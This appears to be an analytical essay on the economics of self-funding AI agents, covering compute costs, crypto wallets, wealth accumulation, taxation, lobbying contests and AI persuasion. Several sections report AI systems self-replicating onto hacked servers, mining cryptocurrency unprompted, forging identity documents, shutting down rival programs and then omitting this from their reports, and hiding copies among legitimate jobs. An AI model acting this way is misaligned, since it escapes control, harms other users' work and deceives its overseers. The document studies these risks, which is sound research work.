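A market has free entry when anyone who expects to profit in it can start selling. Suppose that customers in such a market spend $30,000 an hour on small online jobs, that agents share the work equally, and that each agent rents its computing for $3 an hour. With 5,000 agents, each earns $6 an hour and has $3 left after rent, so people start more of them. With 10,000 agents, each earns just enough to cover its rent, and nobody gains by adding another. If the rent then fell to $1.50, the number of agents would rise to 20,000, and each would again have nothing left. Cheaper compute would therefore increase the number of agents without increasing what each one has left after rent.

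Real customers would buy more work as it got cheaper, so their total spending would not stay at $30,000. People would still add agents until the surplus was gone. The agents could try to agree on a minimum price, though thousands of anonymous sellers would find it hard to enforce. An agent with lower costs than the rest, or a skill they lack, can keep a margin.

Ball expects roughly this kind of underbidding on gig-work platforms. An agent that runs alone has a worse outlook because large operators have much lower costs.

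To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, the chip in the example has to read all 54 gigabytes of weights from its memory. An H200 reads about 4,800 gigabytes a second, so in the simplest set-up it can produce at most 89 tokens a second for a single conversation, or 320,000 an hour. At a rent of $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about $9.40. But the chip can use each reading of the weights to serve many conversations. With 64 customers on the same chip, an operator could in principle produce 64 times as many tokens for the same rent, at about 15 cents per million. The real saving is smaller, because the chip also has separate work to do for each customer. An operator that produced only 16 times as many tokens would still pay about 60 cents per million, compared with $9.40 for an agent using the chip alone.

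Operators can also have agents share the ordinary computers that run their tools. *Held While Waiting* (2026) models a service with about 1,000 agent sessions in progress. Assuming half a gigabyte per environment, the sessions need 514 gigabytes of memory if each has its own environment, but 18.5 gigabytes if 64 sessions share each one. However, a failure in a shared process affects all the sessions using it.

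A lone agent could get the same saving on its chip if it found enough work to run 64 jobs at once. It could also buy tokens from a large operator at the low price, perhaps through a service like Venice.ai, but the seller could refuse to serve it. An agent that rents a chip and keeps its own copy of the weights is harder to switch off, but in this example it pays many times as much per token.

### A flood of agents or a thin living

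*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the same break-even condition and imagines an open-weight agent that, when told to make as much money as possible, covers its computing costs and earns a modest profit. If the return beat the stock market by enough to cover the extra risk, investors would launch huge numbers of such agents. Agents without legal or ethical limits might earn more, so many would turn to scams and ransomware. Governments and terrorist groups could release agents that attack an enemy and fund themselves. The post gives about a 35 per cent chance that something like this happens within a few years.

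Readers of the post gave several reasons for doubt. One hoped profit margins would narrow quickly once everyone tried it. Another pointed out that the best available models are expensive to run. A third argued that a company with its own compute, cheap electricity and existing customers could always start another worker for less than it costs to keep a lone agent running. The same reader thought crime would not help a lone agent either, because cartels and intelligence agencies would run their own agents with similar advantages.

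Narrow margins limit how much each agent earns, but not how many agents can run. The 10,000 agents in the example make no profit, yet they would send as many messages and use as many chips as 10,000 profitable ones. Economies of scale are a better objection, because they would drive out the lone agents. But this objection is weaker where a sponsor is willing to lose money. If large operators pushed pay down to $2 an hour, a self-funding agent that costs $3 an hour to run would stop, but a government that wanted the agent for sabotage could keep it running by covering the $1 an hour shortfall.

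Ball guesses that many self-sovereign agents will commit crimes or help others to, because crime sometimes pays better than piecework. Besides theft, he mentions blackmail, since an agent could cheaply search large amounts of data for secrets that people would pay to keep hidden. Competition would lower criminal agents' earnings too, but a reader of the LessWrong post noted that lawful businesses would use up the honest opportunities and leave the criminal ones alone. The criminal opportunities may be large, since Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year, although criminals receive much less than their victims lose.

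Agents could end up committing crimes even if none of them prefers to. If lawful work pays $2 an hour and an agent costs $3 an hour to run, the agents that refuse to break the law run out of money and the others remain. Ball thinks a government ban on all self-sovereign agents would have a similar effect, because it would shut them out of lawful work and push more of them into crime. He says he is unsure how many agents the market could support and how many of them would be honest. Both numbers depend partly on how good agents are at business.

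### Agents in business

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, which tests agents in commercial settings, had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. The best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 in cash and stock at the end of its five runs. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. But the same model's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that collapsed after it misread a delivery date, lost track of an order or turned to something irrelevant, and the models rarely recovered.

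The scores did not include the cost of running the model. A run used more than 20 million tokens, mostly text that the model read. Anthropic then charged $3 per million tokens for such text, so a run would have cost $60 or somewhat more, against an average gain of about $1,700. Claude would have covered its own compute many times over, and its unreliability was a bigger obstacle than its running cost. It also had no competitors in the simulated market to push its margins down.

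Claude did worse with real customers. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let employees talk it into discounts. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had mostly ended the loss-making weeks.

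These results are old for a field in which METR's time horizon has been growing eightfold in a year, and current models would presumably make fewer such mistakes. Errors like forgetting an order go away as models get better at long tasks. The same progress may not protect an agent from customers who want its money, and an agent with its own wallet would meet many of them.

### Agents with cryptocurrency

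Some agents already trade with real money that they own, or at least hold in a wallet they control. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reviews these agents and the harm they could do. Juels works at Cornell Tech and at IC3, a cryptocurrency research group.

The best-known success is Terminal of Truths, an agent that held a meme token, a cryptocurrency with no use beyond speculation. The agent promoted the token online until its holding was worth more than $1 million. If the agent could sell at that price, $1 million would rent the chip in the worked example for 38 years at $3 an hour. But the agent made money because it was a novelty, and the next thousand agents to promote a token would have to compete for the same speculators' money.

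Losses have been just as sudden. An agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker took over AIxbt, another popular agent, and made it send them $100,000 of its cryptocurrency. A bank might have reversed either payment, but nobody can reverse a transaction on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns what. An agent with a small margin can lose its whole reserve in one such incident.

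Governments can usually order a bank to freeze an account, but most cryptocurrencies have no institution that could carry out such an order. This makes such losses permanent, but it also protects an agent's gains. Marino and Juels describe an agent that sets up a pyramid scheme after someone tells it to increase its holdings however it sees fit. Its victims might never learn who ran the agent, and the contract that collects their money would keep operating even after the police had identified the contract. States have more control where cryptocurrency connects to the rest of the economy, because exchanges often have to check their customers' identities and issuers of stablecoins, which track the value of ordinary money, can freeze those coins. But some exchanges enforce identity checks poorly, and some countries don't require them.

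Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had set out, without being told to, to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by performing calculations for a blockchain. Mining on rented AI chips would rarely cover the rent, but it is profitable for an agent whose developer pays for the chips.

### Money that cannot buy a server

Having money doesn't guarantee that an agent can spend it on compute. Most companies that rent out servers want a payment card or bank account, and banks have to check who their customers are. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, setting up a working copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the component tasks but did not pose a credible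 threat of self-replicating. One task was to pass a simple identity check with fabricated documents, an ability the institute considered crucial for a rogue agent to access ordinary finance.

Paying for compute was one of the hardest tasks for AI models, according to *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian reprint of a TechCrunch article on compute as the main obstacle for rogue agents. The documents the models forged to pass identity checks often looked like crude drawings. This barrier is probably weakening, because newer models could make better forgeries and people now connect their agents to bank accounts that have already passed these checks.

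Some developers want to remove it altogether. *Personality Self-Replicators*, another post from the same forum, discusses Moltbunker, a project that offered to let agents start and copy themselves across a network with no central operator. The author thought it was likely a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

### Running on stolen machines

An agent that takes over someone else's computer pays no rent, so it can survive however little it earns. But owners eventually notice and remove it, so its survival depends on m, the average number of further machines it takes over from each machine before that happens. Suppose an agent needs ten hours to find and enter a suitable machine. If owners notice after five hours on average, m is 0.5 and the agent eventually dies out. If they take 20 hours, m is 2 and the number of machines grows. An agent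 that steals its computing therefore needs to keep m above 1 rather than break even, which depends on security staff rather than customers.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published what it called the first demonstration of an AI system carrying out every step of self-replication. Сизов reports that one of Alibaba's Qwen models broke into a vulnerable server, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same to the next server. The chain crossed four machines in less than three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 completed Palisade's test in 6 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than a year later, completed it in 81 per cent. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a warning that people will soon be unable to switch off an AI system that has gone rogue.

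The rise from 6 to 81 per cent is strong evidence that copying is no longer the main difficulty. It is weaker evidence about m, because the models could reach suitable servers. Most computers on the internet don't have 54 gigabytes of memory on a fast chip. Those that do are expensive, and their owners tend to watch the bills. An agent could run a smaller model on ordinary machines, but it would be worse at breaking into the next machine.

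Companies that develop AI have many suitable chips in one place. Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more plausible inside those companies, where the systems are already set up to run large models. An agent copied this way wouldn't need to earn money, only to go unnoticed among legitimate jobs. Gray thinks people might not notice it until it was too late.

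Thieves can also steal access to a model without taking over the machine it runs on. In December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity disclosed that an agent had spent two weeks trying to steal credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells the use of several developers' models. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes at its peak and that every attempt failed. Perplexity's agent platform detected the probing and alerted the security staff. But the attacker's files showed that the agent had stolen secrets from two other companies and had taken control of a customer's workspace at one of them.

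This agent was working for a human operator, who had set its goal, but it did much of the rest alone. In one campaign, a single worker agent created 276 follow-up tasks for itself in 19.5 hours. It recorded 37 approaches as dead ends and later went back to 19 of them for new ideas. Two weeks of this work on one chip would cost about $1,000 at the hourly rent of $3 in the worked example. The operator could spread that cost over many targets and profit from a single success. A company that repels the agent therefore protects itself but may do little to make the attacks unprofitable.

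### Taking compute from another agent

Two agents can also compete for compute on a machine that both are allowed to use. Huang and colleagues tested a scenario in which an agent has to process a large file on a shared computer with too little free memory. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up which programs were using the memory and shut down a rival agent. A run counts as a failure only if the agent carries out the harmful act and a second model monitoring the agent doesn't catch it.

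Qwen3.5-27B failed in this sense in 48 per cent of cases across five scenarios about competition with other agents, including the memory shortage. The rate fell to 37 per cent when the monitor knew which kinds of deception the model was prone to. But the instructions in the memory scenario told the agent that competing for limited resources involves direct shutdowns, so the result shows what a model will do when someone pushes it to compete. The same model scored low on Huang and colleagues' separate measures of power-seeking. An operator who wants an aggressive agent may therefore not need a model that generally seeks power.

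In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, with no pressure to take resources from other programs. Each task needed something another program was already using, such as chip memory, disk space, a locked file or a meeting room. The agents were technically able to stop the other program but had not been given permission to do so. Across 17 models and 268 cases, the agent finished its own task and left the other program broken in 44.5 per cent of runs. Rates for individual combinations of model and agent software ranged from 25.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max.

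In one case, a user asked GPT-5.5 to start a training job on the available chip, which was busy running another model. GPT-5.5 shut that model down, started the job and reported only that training was under way. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict with another task in 64.7 per cent of runs, and in about two-thirds of those they deliberately interfered with that task anyway. When the interference succeeded, their final message mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference 31.9 per cent of the time.

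Takeovers were much rarer, at 13.9 per cent, when the two tasks could have run side by side at a slower speed. They happened in more than half of the cases where one program held a lock on something the other needed. This suggests that the frequency of takeovers depends heavily on how a machine's owner divides it up. But only ten of the cases involved AI chips, and Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often takeovers happen in ordinary use.

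All of these agents were working for a user, and none had to pay for its own computing. An agent whose survival depended on the chip would have at least as much to gain from taking it. When Xie and colleagues added an instruction to leave other people's tasks alone, the rate of successful takeovers fell only a little, to 38.2 per cent. They therefore recommend quotas, isolation and narrower permissions that stop an agent from reaching another's task.

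## What happens to wealth, wages and taxes if agents accumulate

When one agent shuts down another to get its chip, the number of chips stays the same. But agents in an economy also produce things, so they can take a growing share of resources without making people poorer. Whether people end up poorer depends largely on who owns the resources in fixed supply, such as land.

### Machines as earners and buyers

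Economists usually treat people as agents and machines as objects. People work, consume and decide what to buy, and machines are among the things they buy. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, dropped this distinction. In his model every entity, human or machine, supplies work and absorbs resources to maintain, improve or multiply itself. A person's food and a machine's electricity play the same role. The size of each population then changes according to

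N′ = G(x) × N

where N is the population now, N′ is the population in the next period, x is the amount of resources each member absorbs, and G is a growth factor that depends on x. If G is 1, the population stays the same size, and the x that achieves this is the subsistence level.

Korinek used this idea to relabel the US national accounts for 2018. Consumption, which he calls human absorption, was 68 per cent of GDP. Investment, or machine absorption, was 18 per cent, and government spending, which he treats as shared, was 17 per cent. (The total exceeds 100 because the US imported more than it exported.) The labels are rough, since investment includes houses. But Korinek thinks the accounts greatly understate what AI absorbs, because companies record most spending on AI as a running cost rather than as investment.

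### Growing output and rising rents

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), a simple version of the model has human and machine workers who can replace each other and one resource in fixed supply:

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1 − α)

Y is output and T is the fixed resource, which could be land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that each human and each machine does. In a competitive market, the owners of the fixed resource receive a share α of output as rent, and the workers receive the rest.

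Suppose α is one half and 100 people live on 100 plots of land. Each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output a year to survive. They produce 100 units, of which 50 are wages and 50 are rent, so they can all survive as long as they own the land. Someone then invents a machine that does as much work as a person but needs only a quarter of a unit a year for upkeep. Adding machines is profitable until one more would produce only enough to cover its upkeep, which happens at 300 machines.

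| | Before | With 300 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wage per worker, human or machine | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rent per plot | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Human income if people own all the land | 100 | 125 |

Output has doubled, but the wage has halved and land costs twice as much to use. If people own all the land, they are better off, because their rents have risen by more than their wages have fallen. If agents own half the land, people receive only 75 units, too little to keep 100 people alive. People have to own at least three quarters of the land to be no worse off than before.

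If agents owned all the land and spent the rent on more machines, the economy would settle at 1,600 machines and an output of 400, with no people. Korinek argues that an economy doesn't need humans to buy what it produces, because machines can produce for other machines.

He also proves, more generally, that if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep all the income from scarce resources and agents own none of them. The second is that agents have no use for the scarce resources that go into what people consume. The third is that agents need something that only human labour can help produce. It is hard to be confident that the second condition would hold, because data centres and farms both use land and energy. Chips are different because a shortage should ease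 as new factories open.

People who own land could still lose it by selling it. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, expects that agents could accumulate property lawfully because they are more productive or more patient than people. One of his remedies is a "human reservation", in which people hold resources under restricted property rights. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that if humans and AI systems ran parallel economies on one planet, they might come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and a capable enough AI could disregard human property rights.

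### From 1 per cent of wealth to half

How quickly agents could come to own a large share depends on the difference between two growth rates. Let R be the ratio of agents' wealth to people's wealth. If agents' wealth grows at a rate a each year and people's at a rate h, then after t years

R(t) = R(0) × ((1 + a) / (1 + h))^t

Suppose agents start with 1 per cent of all wealth, so that R, the ratio of their wealth to people's, starts at 1/99. If agents' wealth grows by 20 per cent a year and people's by 5 per cent, R grows by a factor of 1.20 / 1.05, or about 1.143, every year. Agents own half of all wealth when R reaches 1, which takes ln(99) / ln(1.143), or about 34 years.

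| Years | Agents' share of wealth | People's wealth, as a multiple of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 12.7% | 2.7 |
| 30 | 35.7% | 4.3 |
| 40 | 67.8% | 7.0 |

After 20 years, agents would hold about an eighth of the country's wealth and citizens would be more than twice as rich as before, so a finance minister might reasonably think things were going well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this relative disempowerment: people keep getting richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The example with the plots shows how relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment. Even someone with seven times as much money is worse off if rent and food cost ten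 times as much.

The growth rates in this calculation are invented. The nearest thing to evidence is in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business article about Korinek's work. He estimated that the machine side of the economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade, while the human side had almost stagnated. But his main examples of machine entities were technology companies such as Google and Facebook, whose shareholders are people.

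### What the 34 years depend on

The calculation assumes that agents own what they earn. If each agent belongs to a person, its wealth is that person's wealth, and the table shows a growing gap between people who own successful agents and people who don't. *How to Count AIs* proposes that AI systems hold assets through companies with human owners, and argues that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's would have little reason to let it spend the company's assets on its own projects. This protection depends on the owner noticing the spending, and it doesn't cover an agent that keeps its savings in a crypto wallet, where holding the key matters more than legal title.

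The agents must also reinvest all their returns. If they paid half of their 20 per cent return to their developers, their wealth would grow by 10 per cent a year and take about 99 years to reach half of the total. If they paid out three quarters, it would grow no faster than people's and their share would stay at 1 per cent. Of the arrangements Qu and colleagues describe, the one in which each copy keeps all its income therefore deserves the most attention, even if it's rare at first.

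Reinvestment raises a similar problem between countries. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreigners end up owning about 70 per cent of a country's capital if none of their profits leave the country, and none of it if they take all their profits home. But taking the profits home also cuts the country's output to 70–75 per cent of what it would have been. A government that wants foreign-owned agents to invest locally may have to accept more foreign ownership.

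The calculation also leaves out taxes. An annual tax of 12.5 per cent on agents' wealth would cancel their advantage, since 1.20 × 0.875 = 1.05. But a government would have to find the wealth first, and other governments might offer a lower rate. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that a wealth tax still redistributes at realistic rates, but that some of the apparent gain in equality reflects only rich people's capital leaving the country. This share grows as the tax rate rises.

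The weakest assumption is probably that agents keep earning 20 per cent. Free entry would push their returns down, as it did for the 10,000 agents in the earlier example. High returns are also harder to find for an investor with half the world's wealth than for one with 1 per cent. Once agents held half, total wealth would have to grow by 12.5 per cent a year for both growth rates to continue, which would be possible only if AI had sped up the whole economy.

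### Wages among copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson also predicted falling wages, but his argument relies on machine minds being easy to copy. In *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001), he modelled computers that become cheaper over time. While they are expensive, employers use them only for tasks at which they are much better than people. This makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. As computers get cheaper, they take over tasks at which they are only slightly better, and wages fall. The economy then grows much faster, but the number of machine minds grows faster still, so each has less to consume.

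Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a hypothetical economy in which the AI workers are software copies of human brains. Copying a trained lawyer requires only hardware, not years of training, so free entry pushes legal fees down to roughly the cost of running a copy. If that cost is $3 an hour, a human lawyer of the same ability can't charge more than $3 either, even if that doesn't cover her food and rent.

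Hanson's copies are poor, which fits badly with the calculation in which agents come to own half of all wealth. Minds that spend everything they earn on upkeep can't save, and the surplus goes to whoever owns the hardware, land and energy, who could be people. Korinek describes machines in this position as "emancipated but broke". Agents could get rich only if some of them owned scarce assets or had skills that nobody could copy. For people who live on wages, it makes little difference whether the owners are agents or other people.

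A common reply is that people would always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if agents did every job better, they would gain by concentrating on the jobs where their lead was largest and paying people to do the rest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts this for the short term but, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects it to stop applying once AI is cheap and effective enough. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. Korinek's example is the horse, which worked alongside people for centuries. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

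A more hopeful reply is that AI would make scarce things less scarce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, and suggests that the resulting technology could give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. Better crops and cheaper power would work like extra plots in Korinek's example. But these improvements would have to arrive faster than agents multiplied, and people would need income to buy the food and power.

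### Why growth may not fill the treasury

Governments would probably notice the change in their budgets well before anyone went hungry. Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. If a government took 40 per cent of wages and 20 per cent of profits, and automation moved 5 per cent of national income from wages to profits, it would lose revenue worth 1 per cent of national income. The economy would have to grow to make up the loss, but people in richer economies also tend to want better hospitals and schools.

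Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimated these effects for the 27 EU countries in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and the economy grows by 12 per cent. If public services grow by 11.3 per cent to keep up with demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of the economy's total value added. The government could avoid this increase in the deficit without raising taxes by limiting the growth of services to 7.3 per cent. If it didn't expand services at all, the deficit would fall by 1.5 per cent of value added.

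Most governments can manage this problem. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, wages rise, partly because businesses can rent as much capital as they like at a fixed world price. When they hold capital fixed instead, wages fall, much as they do in Korinek's model when land is fixed.

The fiscal outlook is worse if foreigners own the machines. Income paid abroad escapes the country's consumption tax, and also its capital tax if governments tax owners where they live. The deficit can then rise even when public services don't grow. A self-sovereign agent with no country of residence would be even harder to tax based on residence.

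Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe two stages in how taxation could change. As wages shrink, governments can rely mainly on taxing what people consume. Later, autonomous AI systems may absorb so many resources for their own purposes that human consumption becomes too small to provide enough revenue. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because capital taken now can't grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 per cent.

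A tax at that rate would raise a lot of money from rich agents, but it wouldn't stop them from getting richer. In the earlier example, they would own half of all wealth after about 50 years instead of 34, assuming the government spent the revenue rather than investing it.

### A state that can do without its taxpayers

Even if a government solved its revenue problem, its citizens might still be worse off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to educate its people and keep them productive, and it depends on most of them paying willingly. If automated companies provided the revenue instead, the government would lose much of that reason.

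Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A rentier state can leave most citizens untaxed and use the resource income to keep the army and powerful families loyal. But an oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse orders. A government that had automated those jobs as well would depend on its people less than any oil state does.

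*Position* (2026), a paper that supports taxing the tokens AI systems process, makes the same comparison. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. This mistake matters because well-off Saudis are better evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument than poor ones would be. Their government has paid for their comfort without letting them vote on who governs.

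Political scientists disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If institutions that predate oil money tend to survive it, the timing of reforms matters. *Position* likewise urges governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

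*How to Count AIs* responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people could still vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits, perhaps first to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues counter that redistribution makes people depend on the state just when the state no longer depends on them. Taxpayers can threaten to withhold their taxes, but people who live on government payments have no similar leverage to keep those payments coming.

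Giving people ownership instead of payments would answer part of this objection. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has proposed taxing capital and using the money to distribute ownership to citizens, and Korinek and Lockwood discuss giving everyone a stake in AI companies. Shareholders don't need a new vote in parliament each year to receive dividends. A government with automated police could still seize the shares, but taking something people already own is politically harder than cutting a benefit.

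For the state itself, this could look like success. With more revenue and fewer people able to obstruct it, the state could come closer to its usual aims while serving its citizens worse. This holds only as long as the state controls the source of the money. Unlike the owners of an oil field, the owners of an AI business can often move its work to another country's data centres, so a government that relied on them for most of its budget would have to keep them happy.

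### Keeping agents in a separate market

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them Google DeepMind researchers, propose partly separating the markets in which AI agents trade with one another, which they call a sandbox economy, from the human economy. The more permeable a sandbox economy is, the more easily money and crises pass between it and the human economy. They expect a large and highly permeable one to emerge by accident unless someone designs an alternative.

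The design includes a separate currency for agents. They could trade in it thousands of times a second, and a crash like the one in 2010 would do less damage to the ordinary economy. Rules on exchanging it for ordinary money could also limit accumulation. An agent with a fortune in agent currency couldn't buy farmland with it unless the rules allowed the exchange. Tomašev and colleagues, however, propose the currency mainly for insulation and coordination.

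They also suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of the currency to bid for shared resources such as compute. For example, if two assistants want the same holiday home for their users, the one whose user cares less could give way in return for a payment and spend it on something its user wants more. The proposal follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test, under which a division is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share.

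Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A more capable agent could get more out of the same budget, and people without agents would need some other way to be represented. A completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to do anything of value. No single company or government can decide how permeable the market is, because that depends on what all of them do. An agent that already holds cryptocurrency would have little reason to join a market that restricted its spending.

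Giving agents a separate currency also wouldn't stop them from competing with people for physical resources. If agents bid up the price of compute in their own currency, operators would have a reason to build more data centres, which need the same land and electricity as everyone else. Households on a strained grid would then pay more for power. Protecting them would require limiting how much electricity data centres could draw, or reserving a share of the supply that agents could not buy.

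## How agents could compete for political influence

Data-centre operators would gain a lot from the repeal of a rule that reserves electricity for households, and so would any agent that pays for its own compute. Agents with savings would similarly gain from stopping a tax on their wealth. An agent that wanted to change such rules, or whose principal did, could persuade the public, pay or lobby decision-makers, or become an adviser they rely on.

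### What a contest for influence costs

A contest is a competition in which each side spends resources for a chance at a prize and does not get the spending back. The economist Gordon Tullock, in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), compared lobbying to a lottery in which effort buys tickets. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) writes the payoff of contestant i as

U_i = v_i × x_i / (x_1 + … + x_n) − c_i × x_i

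Here x_i is the contestant's effort (such as the number of messages it sends), v_i is the value it places on the prize, and c_i is its cost per unit of effort. The fraction is its chance of winning, so an agent that sends 50 of the 100 messages a legislator receives has a 50 per cent chance.

Suppose n rivals all value the prize at V and pay $1 per unit of effort. Each adds effort until one more dollar raises its chance of winning by just enough to be worth a dollar. If X is everyone's effort together, this happens when V × (X − x) / X² = 1. All the rivals choose the same x, so X = n × x, and solving for x gives V(n − 1)/n². Total spending is therefore

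V × (n − 1) / n

For a tax break worth $10 million, the results are as follows.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Average profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 5 | $1.6 million | $8 million | $0.4 million |
| 10 | $0.9 million | $9 million | $0.1 million |

Together, two rivals spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend nine tenths of it. How much of this is wasted depends on what the money does. Messages that explain a policy may be useful to voters. But when the prize only moves money from one group to another, as a tax break does, and the rivals' messages cancel out, the country has used compute and electricity for no benefit.

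In the lottery, doubling a contestant's effort doubles its tickets. In some contests a small lead is more decisive, and economists model this by raising each contestant's effort to a power. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that equal contestants put in total effort worth the entire prize once the power reaches 2. Contests with several stages are less wasteful. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total effort always stays below the value of the prize if the contest can end after a limited number of battles, partly because a contestant that falls behind has less reason to go on. The fight over a bill that must pass a committee and two chambers is a contest of this kind.

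Rivals are seldom equal. Wealth itself makes no difference in Tullock's formula, but a rich agent can buy equipment that lowers its cost per message. In the earlier example, a large operator produced tokens at a sixteenth of the cost to an agent with a chip to itself. If the two competed by sending messages, the operator would win 16 times out of 17, and each would spend only about 5.5 per cent of the prize. The lone agent would limit its spending because another message would hardly improve its chances.

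The same discouragement affects larger groups. If one of ten rivals has costs a quarter as high as the others', each of the other nine cuts its spending from 9 per cent of the prize to 2.6 per cent, and total spending falls from 90 per cent to 42 per cent. If two rivals have equally low costs, any rival whose costs are more than twice theirs does best to spend nothing. A state may therefore have to choose between a contest among equals, with high spending, and one with less spending that the same agent nearly always wins.

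Roman Sheremeta's review *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) found that people in laboratory contests usually spend much more than the formula predicts. It is an open question whether AI agents would do the same. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collected 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games and found none on Tullock contests.

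### Persuading the public

Researchers know much more about how well AI persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

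Training and instructions mattered more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute would add 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers also built a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. The small model would fit on the single chip in the earlier example. If cheap agents can persuade about as well as expensive ones, contests for public opinion will be closer to contests between equals, in which the rivals spend most of the prize.

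*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, it still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

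The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Similarly, most of the models that El and Zou trained to win an audience in *Moloch's Bargain* became less truthful.

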